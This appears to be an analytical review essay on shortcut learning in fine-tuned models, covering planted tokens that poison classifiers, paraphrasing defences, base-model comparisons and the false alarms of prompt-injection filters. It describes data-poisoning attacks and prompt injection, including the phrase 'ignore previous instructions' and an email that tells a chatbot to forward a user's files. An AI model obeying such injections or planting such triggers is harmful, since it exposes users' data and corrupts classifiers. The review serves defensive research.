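| Reviews that contained a date in training | Test reviews labelled negative | Test reviews labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| All the negative ones | 24,686 | 314 |
| All the positive ones | 512 | 24,488 |

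Half of the test reviews are positive. With the date tied to "negative", the model therefore mislabelled at least 97% of them.

The model in the top row, which the paper labels "base model", had ordinary fine-tuning with no planted dates, although the label suggests no fine-tuning. Mateos Salles (2026) explains this in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, a thesis that brings this work together.

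In the thesis, the dates differed from one review to the next, so the model must have learned something about dates in general, which is broader than a rule about a single token. A date such as 2014-09-25 is also usually several tokens. The researchers got similar results with a single date throughout. They did not test whether the rule would still apply to a date written out in words, which would be the closest equivalent of replacing `Invoke-WebRequest` with `iwr`.

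As in the counting experiments with a perfect coincidence, the cue worked for every training example. Mateos Salles's image experiments show how much it can help to include some examples without the cue. He gave each of ten classes of image its own patch and fine-tuned the vision part of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With patches on three-quarters of the training images, the model scored 3 to 4 points higher on test images patched in the same way than on clean ones. With patches on all of them, the difference was 77 to 89 points. To classify the unpatched quarter, the model had to learn what the objects look like. But every patch in this test agreed with the right label, so the small difference doesn't show how much a misleading patch would affect the model. The actor study suggests the effect could still be large.

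### What the main measure can show

Most of the results in *LoRA Users Beware* compare accuracy on two versions of the test set, one with tokens inserted in the same pattern as in training and one clean. The researchers subtract the clean accuracy from the accuracy with tokens and call the difference "accuracy degradation". The name is confusing, because a gap of 4 points means that the model did 4 points *better* with the tokens. The higher score is a warning sign because it shows that the model is using them.

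The size of the gap is hard to compare between datasets. If half the examples of one class contain the token, only those examples can benefit. With accuracy averaged over the classes, the largest possible gap is

largest gap = share of the class that contains the token ÷ number of classes

| Dataset | Classes | Largest possible gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 25 points |
| Sentences from financial news | 3 | 16.7 points |
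| Common-sense questions | 5 | 10 points |
| Biographies sorted by occupation | 28 | 1.8 points |

A gap of 0.9 points on the biographies is therefore half the maximum. Several models reached almost exactly 10 points on the common-sense questions, which is the maximum there.

The gap also can't exceed the model's error rate on clean text. The largest model in the main experiments, Llama-3-8B, had gaps below 1 point on film reviews, while the smallest, a Snowflake Arctic model with 22 million parameters, had gaps of 7 to 20 points. The larger model may have been less affected by the tokens, or it may have made few mistakes for them to correct. Inserting tokens that point to the wrong label, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with names, would distinguish these cases. Size alone evidently doesn't prevent the effect, since a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a gap of 12.3 points in a single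 run.

### Adapter rank

Sekhsaria and colleagues also tested whether a LoRA adapter's rank, which limits the number of directions in which it can change each weight matrix, affects how easily a model picks up a shortcut. They tried ranks from 1 to 64. These are the gaps on film reviews for a Snowflake model with 335 million parameters, when half the reviews of one class contained planted tokens:

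| Inserted into each affected review | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Country names, 10% of the review's length | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags, 10% of its length | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Dates, 10% of its length | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

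*LoRA Users Beware* concludes that a higher rank makes a model more susceptible to light injection and less susceptible to heavy injection. The abstract of the version listed for a 2026 conference includes only the result for heavy injection, that the lowest-rank adapters are the most vulnerable.

Neither half of the pattern holds in every case. In this model, a single date had slightly less effect at higher ranks, an exception the paper acknowledges. With heavy injection, the gap was smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1 in 14 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, including all six on film reviews but only one of the four on biographies.

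Mateos Salles theorizes that a rank-1 adapter can already capture a planted token because the token pushes the model's internal state in roughly the same direction every time. Judging a review's content takes several directions, which only a higher rank provides. He argues that with heavy injection, the tokens alone no longer explain the training data, so the model uses the higher rank's extra capacity to learn about content, while with light injection, the tokens explain enough that the model gains little from doing so.

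The theory doesn't really explain why the extra capacity should be useful in only one condition. Half of the affected class lacked the token in both conditions, and a rule about the token covers the same reviews whether the token appears once or twenty times. Mateos Salles presents the theory as a set of plausible assumptions, not a proof.

A simpler possible explanation for the results is that rank-1 adapters learn slowly. The small models trained for only 500 steps. In that time, a rank-1 adapter might barely learn to use one country name, which would give a small gap. It might easily learn to use twenty of them but still be bad at classifying reviews, which would give a large gap. Results from longer training support this. With heavy injection in the 22-million-parameter model, the gap at rank 1 fell from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 7.0 after 5,000 and 5.3 after 30,000. At rank 64,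 it fell from 7.0 to 4.3 and stayed there. Most of the difference between the ranks had disappeared, though both still relied on the token to some extent.

The title's warning to LoRA users is also too narrow. When the researchers trained all the weights on film reviews, the gap was 14.8 points for OpenELM-3B, an open model from Apple, and 6.2 for Llama-3.2-3B. With LoRA and heavy injection, the gap was 1.2 to 8.6 points for OpenELM and 1.1 to 1.4 for Llama. The paper doesn't report how many tokens were injected in the full fine-tuning runs, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that full fine-tuning is safer.

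### Attention as a warning sign

This study provides much less evidence about the model's internals than the actor study. Sekhsaria and colleagues did no patching. They measured the entropy of one attention head in the smallest model as it read a review. Entropy is high when attention is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated on a few tokens. In their examples, a review containing one date had an entropy of 6.63 at rank 1, compared with 7.58 for a review without dates. They suggest investigating a dataset if the entropy for one class is consistently below 95% of the entropy for another.

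The examples don't support that threshold well. All of them compare the same two reviews, and the one with dates is much shorter, at about 190 words to the other's 300, counting punctuation. If the head had spread its attention evenly over each review, the entropies would have been about 7.6 and 8.2, a ratio of 92%, so a difference in length alone can cross the threshold. A fairer test would compare each review with a copy of itself without the date.

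Even a reliable drop in entropy would show only that the head attends to the date. Testing whether the label depends on that attention would require patching or ablation. The study also did not look for the same attention pattern before fine-tuning, so it provides no evidence about whether the pattern was inherited from the base model.

### Paraphrasing the training data

One way to try to remove a stray word that has become tied to a label is to have another language model reword every training example. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, a 2025 companion paper from the project, calls this a partial defence against easy injections, but according to the abstract of the 2026 conference version, no existing checker or preprocessor can clean a dataset. The experiments in the thesis show that each description is correct for different kinds of word.

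Paraphrasing worked fairly well against dates, HTML tags, colours, exclamation marks and country names. The researchers put one such token into every training review and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen2-7B reword the reviews, which left between 3% and 21% of the tokens in place. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and tried to make it mislabel clean test reviews by adding the token. Without paraphrasing, the added token caused a wrong label for 50.1% of reviews, about the maximum, because the other half already have the label that the token makes more likely. With paraphrasing, it did so for 18.8%.

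Paraphrasing may have removed nearly the whole effect if the 18.8% includes the classifier's ordinary mistakes, as the figure's definition seems to allow. That figure stayed between 18% and 22% however many tokens had survived, and the same classifier got 20% of ordinary reviews wrong when it had never seen a planted token. Mateos Salles instead treats the 18.8% as a sign that the attack still partly works.

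Names were much harder to remove, because the paraphrasing model treated them as part of the sentence's meaning. It turned "effective but too-tepid biopic Argentina" into a description of a biographical film about Argentina. "Shakespeare" survived in 45% to 82% of reviews, depending on the dataset and on whether Llama, Qwen or Mistral reworded them. Google's Gemma models often failed to produce a proper paraphrase, which is the only reason they appeared to remove names best. Grammar correctors left 70% to 95% of the planted words in place, as expected, since a correctly spelled name is not a grammatical error.

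The researchers then took eight cases in which more than 75% of the planted names or numbers had survived, and fine-tuned DistilBERT on the paraphrased reviews. Adding the word tied to the opposite label changed 62% to 85% of the model's predictions, and in most cases accuracy fell to nearly zero. This confirms that paraphrasing fails when most of the planted words survive. It doesn't support the thesis's further claim that survival rates of 3% to 21% are enough to compromise a model, because the experiment included no such cases.

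The actor study gives a better reason to worry about planted words that survive in small numbers. A single name in 1% of reviews was enough to make GPT-2 mislabel nearly every review with a misleading name. The surviving dates and countries may have done less harm because they varied between reviews, while each actor's name stayed the same. If so, a defender should worry most about fixed names, which are also among the hardest words to remove by paraphrasing.

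Training on paraphrased reviews can lower accuracy on original reviews, even when no tokens are planted. DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 76.1%, and that of DialoGPT, a conversational model, fell from 78.7% to 59.4%. The larger Snowflake model's accuracy did not fall.

A security team could apply the same idea more reliably to scripts by swapping PowerShell commands for their aliases. Training on both versions would make it harder for a classifier to rely on one spelling. It wouldn't weaken a link between the command itself and a label, because both spellings would appear with that label equally often.

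## Same training data, different base models

The actor study did not establish how much of the shortcut came from GPT-2. Fine-tuning several base models on the same data can help separate the base model's contribution from that of fine-tuning. If all the models learn the same shortcut, the data probably determine it, but if they learn different ones, differences between the base models must affect which shortcut each learns.

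### A classifier built only from inherited features

In the extreme case, training leaves the base model unchanged. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could use either gender or profession to predict the label. Each classifier took as input a language model's activations, averaged over the words of the biography. Training adjusted only the classifier, so any gender or profession features it used must have come from the base model.

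The researchers used two base models, Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B, and tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They report how often the output matched the person's profession and how often it matched the person's gender. From those two figures one can work out the accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and on people who break it:

| Classifier | Pythia, fits the pattern | Pythia, breaks it | Gemma, fits the pattern | Gemma, breaks it |
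|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 24.5% | 99.6% | 35.8% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 92.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Removed, then formula retrained | 95.1% | 91.1% | 97.4% | 92.6% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 92.4% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 94.4% |

The original classifiers misclassified most female professors and male nurses. To repair the classifiers, Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, as in Chopra's study, to rewrite each activation as a short list of active features. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's output, and kept the features with the largest effects, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.

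They then judged each feature by hand, looking at the passages where it was most active and the words it made more likely. One feature responded to female words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they removed it. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), so they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant in Pythia and 43 of the 46 in Gemma. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing.

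The researchers judged the features' relevance themselves, knowing that gender was the planted cue. Crowdworkers rated only how understandable the features were. In Pythia, the researchers' judgements still improved the classifier as much as an automatic selection that used the gender labels, and in Gemma nearly as much. A similar review of a PowerShell classifier would be harder, because it is unclear whether a feature that detects `Invoke-WebRequest` is relevant.

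The third row of the table is the most informative about the base model's role. After removing the features, Marks and colleagues retrained the formula on the same biographies, in which gender still predicted every label. This time it learned to go by profession. Changing only the features available to learn from was enough to produce a different rule.

The layer also matters. Classifiers built on many different layers of Gemma did equally well on biographies like those in training. Marks and colleagues picked the layer whose classifier did worst on the balanced set, so there would be plenty to repair. Gemma's top row therefore overstates how much a typical classifier would rely on gender, and the two models' rows can't be compared fairly.

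Models with frozen base weights don't always rely heavily on shortcuts. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which trains models to simulate how susceptible different groups of people are to misinformation, reports the share of predictions that change when a shortcut cue is removed. On one dataset, the share was 11% for a Qwen model with all its weights trained and zero when only the classification layer was trained. A model can evidently learn to rely on a cue during full fine-tuning, as well as inherit that reliance from its base model.

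### Why gender and not profession

The bottom row of the table shows that both base models contained enough information about profession for a classifier to be over 90% accurate. The original classifiers still relied on gender. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) had proposed an explanation for such cases in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They argued that whether a fine-tuned model uses a shortcut depends on how easily it can extract the shortcut compared with the feature that determines the label, and on how often the training data contradict the shortcut.

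They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length, or MDL. Suppose you have to send someone the labels for a feature, batch by batch. The recipient trains a model on the labels received so far and predicts the next batch, so you need to send only enough bits to correct the predictions. The total is small if the model learns the feature quickly. The relative ease of the true feature is then

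relative ease = MDL(shortcut) ÷ MDL(true feature)

A value above 1 means that the true feature is the easier of the two.

Lovering and colleagues first tested this on a small network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. When the true feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network stopped using the shortcut once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted it. When the true feature was that the first and last numbers matched, its MDL was over a thousand times as high. In that case, the network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

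They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", the verb correctly agrees with "teachers". In one dataset, every grammatical training sentence had a singular noun just before the verb, like "lawyer" here, so the model could use that noun as a shortcut. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the shortcut in place. The researchers added more and more such exceptions until the model reached an F-score of 0.99, which is nearly perfect.

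Across 20 datasets of this kind, a model needed fewer exceptions when the true feature was relatively easy to extract. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In some datasets the true feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, and the models learned the right rule without seeing any exceptions. The ranking model of Jain and colleagues behaved similarly at the lowest learning rate.

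This evidence is partly circular. To compute an MDL, Lovering and colleagues trained the whole model rather than a probe on frozen activations. In the grammar experiments, they measured the true feature by training the model to separate sentences that had both features from sentences that had only the shortcut, the same distinction it later had to learn from the exceptions. To some extent, then, the correlation shows that a model that learns a distinction quickly in one experiment also learns it quickly in another. Lovering and colleagues note that they had not shown ease of extraction to be the cause.

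The correlations also compare different tasks within one model, so they don't show that when a feature is easier to extract from RoBERTa than from BERT, RoBERTa will use it and BERT won't.

### What later work added

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with rewards in place of labels. In one task, GPT-2 had to continue a film review positively if a rating at the start was above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating. Again, the model needed more exceptions when the feature was harder, and in three tasks of increasing difficulty it stopped following the shortcut only when 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts contradicted it.

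The model sometimes unlearned the shortcut without learning the task. In most of the harder tasks, it still responded badly when the true feature appeared without the shortcut, a combination it had never seen in training. With the hardest feature and many exceptions, it tended to write negative reviews regardless of the prompt. Likewise, a fine-tuned classifier that passes a test for one shortcut may have learned some other unintended rule.

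Other studies changed the ease of extraction directly, which is better evidence that it is a cause. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how available a cue in images was to the model separately from how well it predicted the label. Models relied on the cue more when it was more available. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) tested models that read text in two languages one character at a time. They carried more knowledge from one language to the other when both were written in lower-case letters than when each had its own case, because sharing a case made the language harder to recognise. Neither experiment is about fine-tuning a pretrained language model, so they support the general principle more than its application here.

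The circularity is less of a problem in Mehri and Schütze (2026), *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took facts a model had already learned, such as which continent a city is on, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the model on the labels for some places, without explaining the rule, and tested it on others. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich.

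Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the continent from the model's activations. Across 70 such relations, the probe's performance predicted how well the new labels generalised, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 within each of eleven models. It was a better predictor than how reliably the model could state the original fact. When a fine-tuned model gave the wrong label, that label tended to match a continent that the probe also ranked highly for that place.

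Mehri and Schütze studied new facts, not shortcuts, and their correlations also hold within each model. But the result matters to anyone who picks a base model by asking it questions. A model may answer correctly but hold the knowledge in a form that fine-tuning makes little use of, and an easier cue could then take its place.

### BERT and RoBERTa on the same sentence pairs

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) directly compared two base models, BERT and RoBERTa, by fine-tuning both on a well-known collection of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Both are older text models of similar design, but RoBERTa had the stronger pretraining.

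To find possible shortcuts, Ravuru and Srivastava asked GPT-4o for surface patterns in the training pairs, each written as a short test that a computer could run. They kept ten that reliably went with one label. A pattern in the data isn't necessarily one that the model uses, so they also ran a removal test:

1. GPT-4o rewrites a pair so that the pattern disappears and the correct label stays the same.
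2. A program checks that the pattern has gone.
3. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without seeing the old label, and the pair counts only if the labels match.
4. The researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

They counted a cue as used if the average fall was more than 3 percentage points and was significant at the 1% level. Fetterman's rewritten scripts are the same sort of test.

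Six cues passed in both models, three in BERT only and one in neither. The t statistic in the table is the fall divided by its margin of error in one training run, and it has to reach about 2.6 to 2.8 to count:

| Cue | Average fall in points | Rewritten pairs | t, BERT | t, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | 15.0 | 106 | 4.84 | 4.84 |
| Over half the words in common | 13.2 | 188 | 4.52 | 4.20 |
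| High overall share of common words | 11.4 | 141 | 3.85 | 3.53 |
| Second sentence much longer | 11.1 | 93 | 4.16 | 3.02 |
| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | 8.6 | 152 | 4.53 | 2.71 |
| Negation in the second sentence | 7.9 | 421 | 5.75 | 4.24 |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | 10.1 | 47 | 2.81 | 1.38 |
| "Is", "was" or similar, then "no" or "none" | 6.8 | 78 | 3.13 | 0.11 |
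| "And" or "but", then "never" or "always" | 6.7 | 75 | 3.39 | 1.67 |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | 7.4 | 27 | 1.64 | 1.52 |

The drops appear to be BERT's, because Ravuru and Srivastava report that RoBERTa dropped by less than 3 points for the three cues that only BERT used. They call RoBERTa "immune" to those cues.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that RoBERTa ignores all three cues. Each cue was tested on only 47 to 78 pairs, and the cues mostly involve the same negative words as the general negation cue, which RoBERTa does use. Because a t statistic grows with the square root of the number of pairs, RoBERTa's would be only about 1.4, 1.8 and 1.8, in the order of the table, even if it responded to the three cues exactly as it does to negation in general. None of those would pass, and two of the three are close to the measured values. Only the middle cue, with a measured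 value of 0.11, looks like a real absence. BERT does respond more strongly to all three cues than its general use of negation would suggest, so the models probably differ, but by degree.

The cue that failed in both models is a similar case. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, a larger drop than for two of the cues that passed in BERT. But the test had only 27 pairs, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

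The drops may also be inflated. A human reviewer checked 50 of the rewritten sentence pairs and found that the correct label had arguably changed in five, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of all the labels changed, even a perfect classifier could show a drop of up to 10 points. This affects both models, so it matters less for comparing them than for judging how strong each cue is.

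A different test in the same study shows a much larger gap between the base models. HANS is a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading. "The lawyer followed the judge" doesn't imply "the judge followed the lawyer", though the words are the same. These are the accuracies on pairs where the right answer is that the first sentence does not imply the second:

| How the second sentence overlaps with the first | BERT | RoBERTa |
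|---|---|---|
| Same words, rearranged | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| An unbroken stretch of the first sentence | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| A complete phrase or clause from it | 5.3% | 40.7% |

The removal test correctly identified shared words as a cue that both models use. On these pairs, the cue nearly always decided BERT's answer but often didn't decide RoBERTa's. Listing the shortcuts each model uses can therefore miss most of the difference between two models.

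This fits the account of Lovering and colleagues. They cite an earlier finding that about 90% of the training pairs with this kind of overlap have the label "implies". Both models saw the same exceptions in the remaining tenth, and RoBERTa made better use of them, perhaps because its pretraining had made word order and grammar easier to extract. This study didn't measure how easy they were to extract, though. The training also differed slightly, with batches of 450 examples for RoBERTa and 1,024 for BERT, so RoBERTa got over twice as many updates per pass through the data. BERT's result on rearranged words also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points.

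RoBERTa isn't more resistant to shortcuts in general. Ravuru and Srivastava also trained BERT and RoBERTa to recognise toxic comments, using data where mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation often went with the label "toxic". Both models used all ten cues in the data, and for nine of them, removing the cue lowered the probability of "toxic" by amounts within 2 points of each other. Removing religious words, for example, lowered it by 43.0 points in BERT and 42.6 in RoBERTa. Most rewrites removed several cues together, which exaggerates the effect of each one and may make the models look more alike. But RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst group of comments was also slightly lower than BERT's, at 56% compared with 59%. Better pretraining seems to help with a shortcut when it makes the real task easier, and it may have done little to help RoBERTa tell a mention of a group from an attack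 on it.

### Three models and the same emails

Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared larger and newer models on a security task, the detection of spam and phishing emails. They fine-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with LoRA, either on business emails from the energy company Enron alone or on a mixture of three collections. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

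| Model | Parameters | Untuned, mixed test set | Trained and tested on Enron | Trained and tested on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 12 billion | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Bobe and colleagues conclude that Gemma's architecture benefits from varied data and that Llama's can't integrate it. The last column does show that three base models can score very differently after training on the same emails. Gemma had the lowest score before training and the highest after it, so a base model's initial score was a poor predictor of its final score here too.

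Llama's score fell from 0.78 to 0.66, but the two scores come from different test sets, so the fall doesn't show that varied data harmed it. On the mixed set, Llama did slightly better after training on the mixture than it did untuned. To show harm, Bobe and colleagues would have to test the Enron-trained Llama on the mixed set as well. The models also differ in size, pretraining data and instruction training, so architecture is only one possible reason for the gaps between their scores. The scoring counted any answer that didn't begin with "SPAM" or "LEGIT" as wrong, so a low score could be partly due to answers in the wrong format.

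I would not put much weight on the exact ranking of the three models, because some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. Untuned Mistral was 70.9% accurate on the mixed set but at most 66.5% accurate on any of the three collections, which is impossible if the mixed set pools the same emails. In an audit of the data, the tuned Gemma's confident predictions conflicted with the labels of 18% of all emails. That would limit its accuracy on them to 82%, but its accuracy on the mixed test set was 91%. The mixed set may have contained a large share of the one collection where such conflicts were rare.

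The study also doesn't show that the models learned different shortcuts, because Bobe and colleagues looked for one only in Gemma. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a decision. Gemma passed a professional-looking newsletter as legitimate because phrases such as "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". The researchers infer that Gemma had learned to trust a business style. Without the same analysis of Llama and Mistral, we can't tell whether those models had learned this too.

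We also don't know whether fine-tuning built the "detector" heads the study describes. Bobe and colleagues compared a head's attention on an ordinary email and on a version with one suspicious element added. A head in layer 2 linked the word "here" to a numerical web address, and others responded to generic greetings and to threats. They call this a "direct causal link" between a component and a security feature, but they didn't disable or patch any of these heads, so the classifier might ignore what the heads attend to. They also didn't look at the same heads in the untuned model, where an early head could well have treated a string of digits the same way. The heads are only candidates until they are tested as in the actor study, where disabling heads removed most of a shortcut's effect.

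A higher score on unfamiliar data is only weak evidence that a model relies less on shortcuts. In question answering, *Think Twice* (2023) found that base models that did better on new datasets usually relied less on known shortcuts. But some methods for removing shortcuts improved results on new datasets without reducing that reliance, probably because different datasets share the same shortcuts. Even when researchers look for evidence that models learn different cues from the same data, what they find can be weak. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) suggests that detectors built on RoBERTa and DeBERTa learned different features, because how well they generalised correlated with the frequency of the pronoun "It" at 0.385 for one and 0.236 for the other. Those correlations are fairly close, and neither shows that a detector uses the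 pronoun.

### Changing only the starting weights

The comparisons above all change several things at once. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) includes an experiment that changes only the starting weights, though it uses images. The researchers trained two copies of the same network, ResNet-18, on the same photographs of dogs and cats, which contained a planted shortcut. One copy started from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copy that started from random weights relied mostly on the shortcut, while the pretrained copy relied mostly on the animal.

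ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, so the pretrained network had nearly learned the task. A base model whose training never required the relevant distinction would offer less protection. The starting weights also protect only against shortcuts that compete with something the model has already learned. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines accidental patterns in the fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, a family of open chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For instance, requests containing "Write a Python function" tended to have answers without an opening line such as "Sure, here is the code". All three sizes learned the tested patterns, the smallest most consistently. Size may have helped so little because there is no right answer about opening lines for a larger model to have learned.

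Fetterman's comparison has the opposite design. Foundation-Sec and Llama-Instruct share a base model and differ in their later training, so the base model can't explain why only one of them misses rewritten scripts. It might help explain why the misses occur with some commands and not others. For each command family, one could measure how easily Llama-3.1-8B learns to detect the command's name and how easily it learns to separate malicious scripts containing that name from benign ones. If ease of extraction matters here, misses should be most common where detecting the name is much easier than separating the scripts. The prediction is rough because Cisco trained Foundation-Sec on security text, not labelled scripts, but testing it requires only the public base model and the scripts Fetterman already has.

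## Safety filters: trigger words and inherited attention heads

Many companies put a small classifier in front of a chatbot to block dangerous input. Some of these safety filters look for harmful requests. Others look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that someone has asked the chatbot to process, such as an email containing a command to forward the user's files. Developers usually make a filter by fine-tuning a language model on labelled examples.

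Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found that injection filters often flagged harmless sentences because of particular words. A popular filter, ProtectAIv2, classified the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as an attack. Its attention map showed very high weight on "ignore", a word common in attacks because many tell the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions.

The filters make the opposite error to Foundation-Sec, which missed a PowerShell threat when the usual word was absent: they flag harmless inputs that contain the trigger word.

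### The NotInject test

To measure the problem, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed words that had no real connection with attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around the remaining trigger words. The final set has 339 sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. Because all of them are harmless, any alarm a filter raises on the set is false.

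| Filter | Ordinary harmless text flagged | NotInject flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |

The NotInject column alone makes trigger words look more important than they are. PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops flag about two-thirds or more of *ordinary* harmless text, so most of their false alarms would probably occur without any trigger word. Llama Guard 3, which filters harmful content and was not built to detect injections, flags little text of any kind.

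Deleting the trigger words from the same sentences gives a fairer measure of their effect. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, using the 113 sentences that contain three of the trigger words. ProtectAIv2's false alarm rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, and that of PromptGuard 2, a newer version of Meta's filter, fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. Deepset's fell only from 87.6% to 86.7%. The words therefore cause more than half of ProtectAIv2's false alarms on these sentences and almost none of Deepset's, although the two filters look equally sensitive to them in the table above.

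### Which training removes the false alarms

Li and Liu also trained their own filter, InjecGuard, from the small text model DeBERTa-v3-base. After ordinary training, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so the filter had wrongly associated any token it flagged with the attack label. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing random combinations of these tokens, and added the sentences to the training data.

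| Training data and method | NotInject flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Public data sets | 24.8% | 70.2% |
| The same, plus 435 attacks in formats such as email and CSV | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| Plus the 1,000 harmless sentences, by training the finished filter further | 31.9% | 74.8% |
| Plus the 1,000 harmless sentences, by retraining from scratch | 12.7% | 77.4% |

All four versions have the same base model, so it can't explain the differences between them. Training on a few hundred extra attacks made the fault worse, while adding harmless sentences, about 1.3% of the training data, removed most of it. A few contradictory reviews similarly weakened the shortcut in the actor study. Further training on the finished filter helped much less than starting again, which suggests that a word rule is easier to prevent than to remove. A longer or stronger second round of training might have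 worked better.

The result somewhat overstates how well the repair works, because Li and Liu gave GPT-4o-mini the same instructions for the new training sentences and for NotInject. The filter might have learned to recognize GPT-4o-mini's harmless sentences.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested the same remedy on 600 harmless prompts they wrote about security topics and 872 from public collections of chats and instructions. They chose public prompts that mention subjects such as system prompts or security. Their DeBERTa-based filter scored an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data but flagged 48% of the prompts they wrote and 31% of the public ones. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they wrote, but the rate on the public prompts stayed far above the 10% target. A filter built on a different base model, DistilBERT, showed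 the same pattern.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. With the original training, the DeBERTa filter could not get below an average of 22.6% false alarms on the public prompts while keeping its F1 at 0.95 or higher. In one training run, it gave 32% of all harmless prompts an attack probability of at least 0.9, so these were confident mistakes.

Shire and Kim hypothesize that their neural filters rely on words and formats that accompany attacks. Their clearest evidence about words comes from two much simpler detectors. A formula that uses only single words and pairs of words flagged 46% of the public prompts. A fixed list of suspicious phrases, with no training, flagged 23% of all the harmless prompts but caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test. Harmless writing about security evidently shares a lot of vocabulary with attacks, so a filter could learn a word rule, but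 this overlap doesn't show that the neural filters did.

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) put trigger words into harmless requests for six kinds of application, such as a travel assistant. The repaired filter, InjecGuard, wrongly flagged at least 98% of these requests in five applications and 0.88% in the sixth, a Python assistant.

These figures may be wrong. In the same five applications, InjecGuard also missed at least 98% of the attacks, so it separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly but gave them the wrong labels. A filter that relied only on trigger words could produce this pattern, because Kholkar and Ahuja had reworded the attacks to contain fewer trigger words. Swapped labels in the scoring would also produce it. The Python rate of 0.88% is exactly 100% minus the 99.12% reported for two of the other applications, which makes an error more likely.

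Kholkar and Ahuja's own filters provide better evidence about training. They trained one filter for each of three applications, using examples from that application, and false alarms there fell to between 0% and 2%. On NotInject, however, their approach had a false alarm rate of 21%, compared with 12.7% for InjecGuard. In all three studies, harmless training examples helped most with test sentences that resembled them.

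### New results on NotInject

In September 2026, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran NotInject on eight newer filters for harmful content. These are the percentages of harmless sentences flagged:

| Filter | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
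| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
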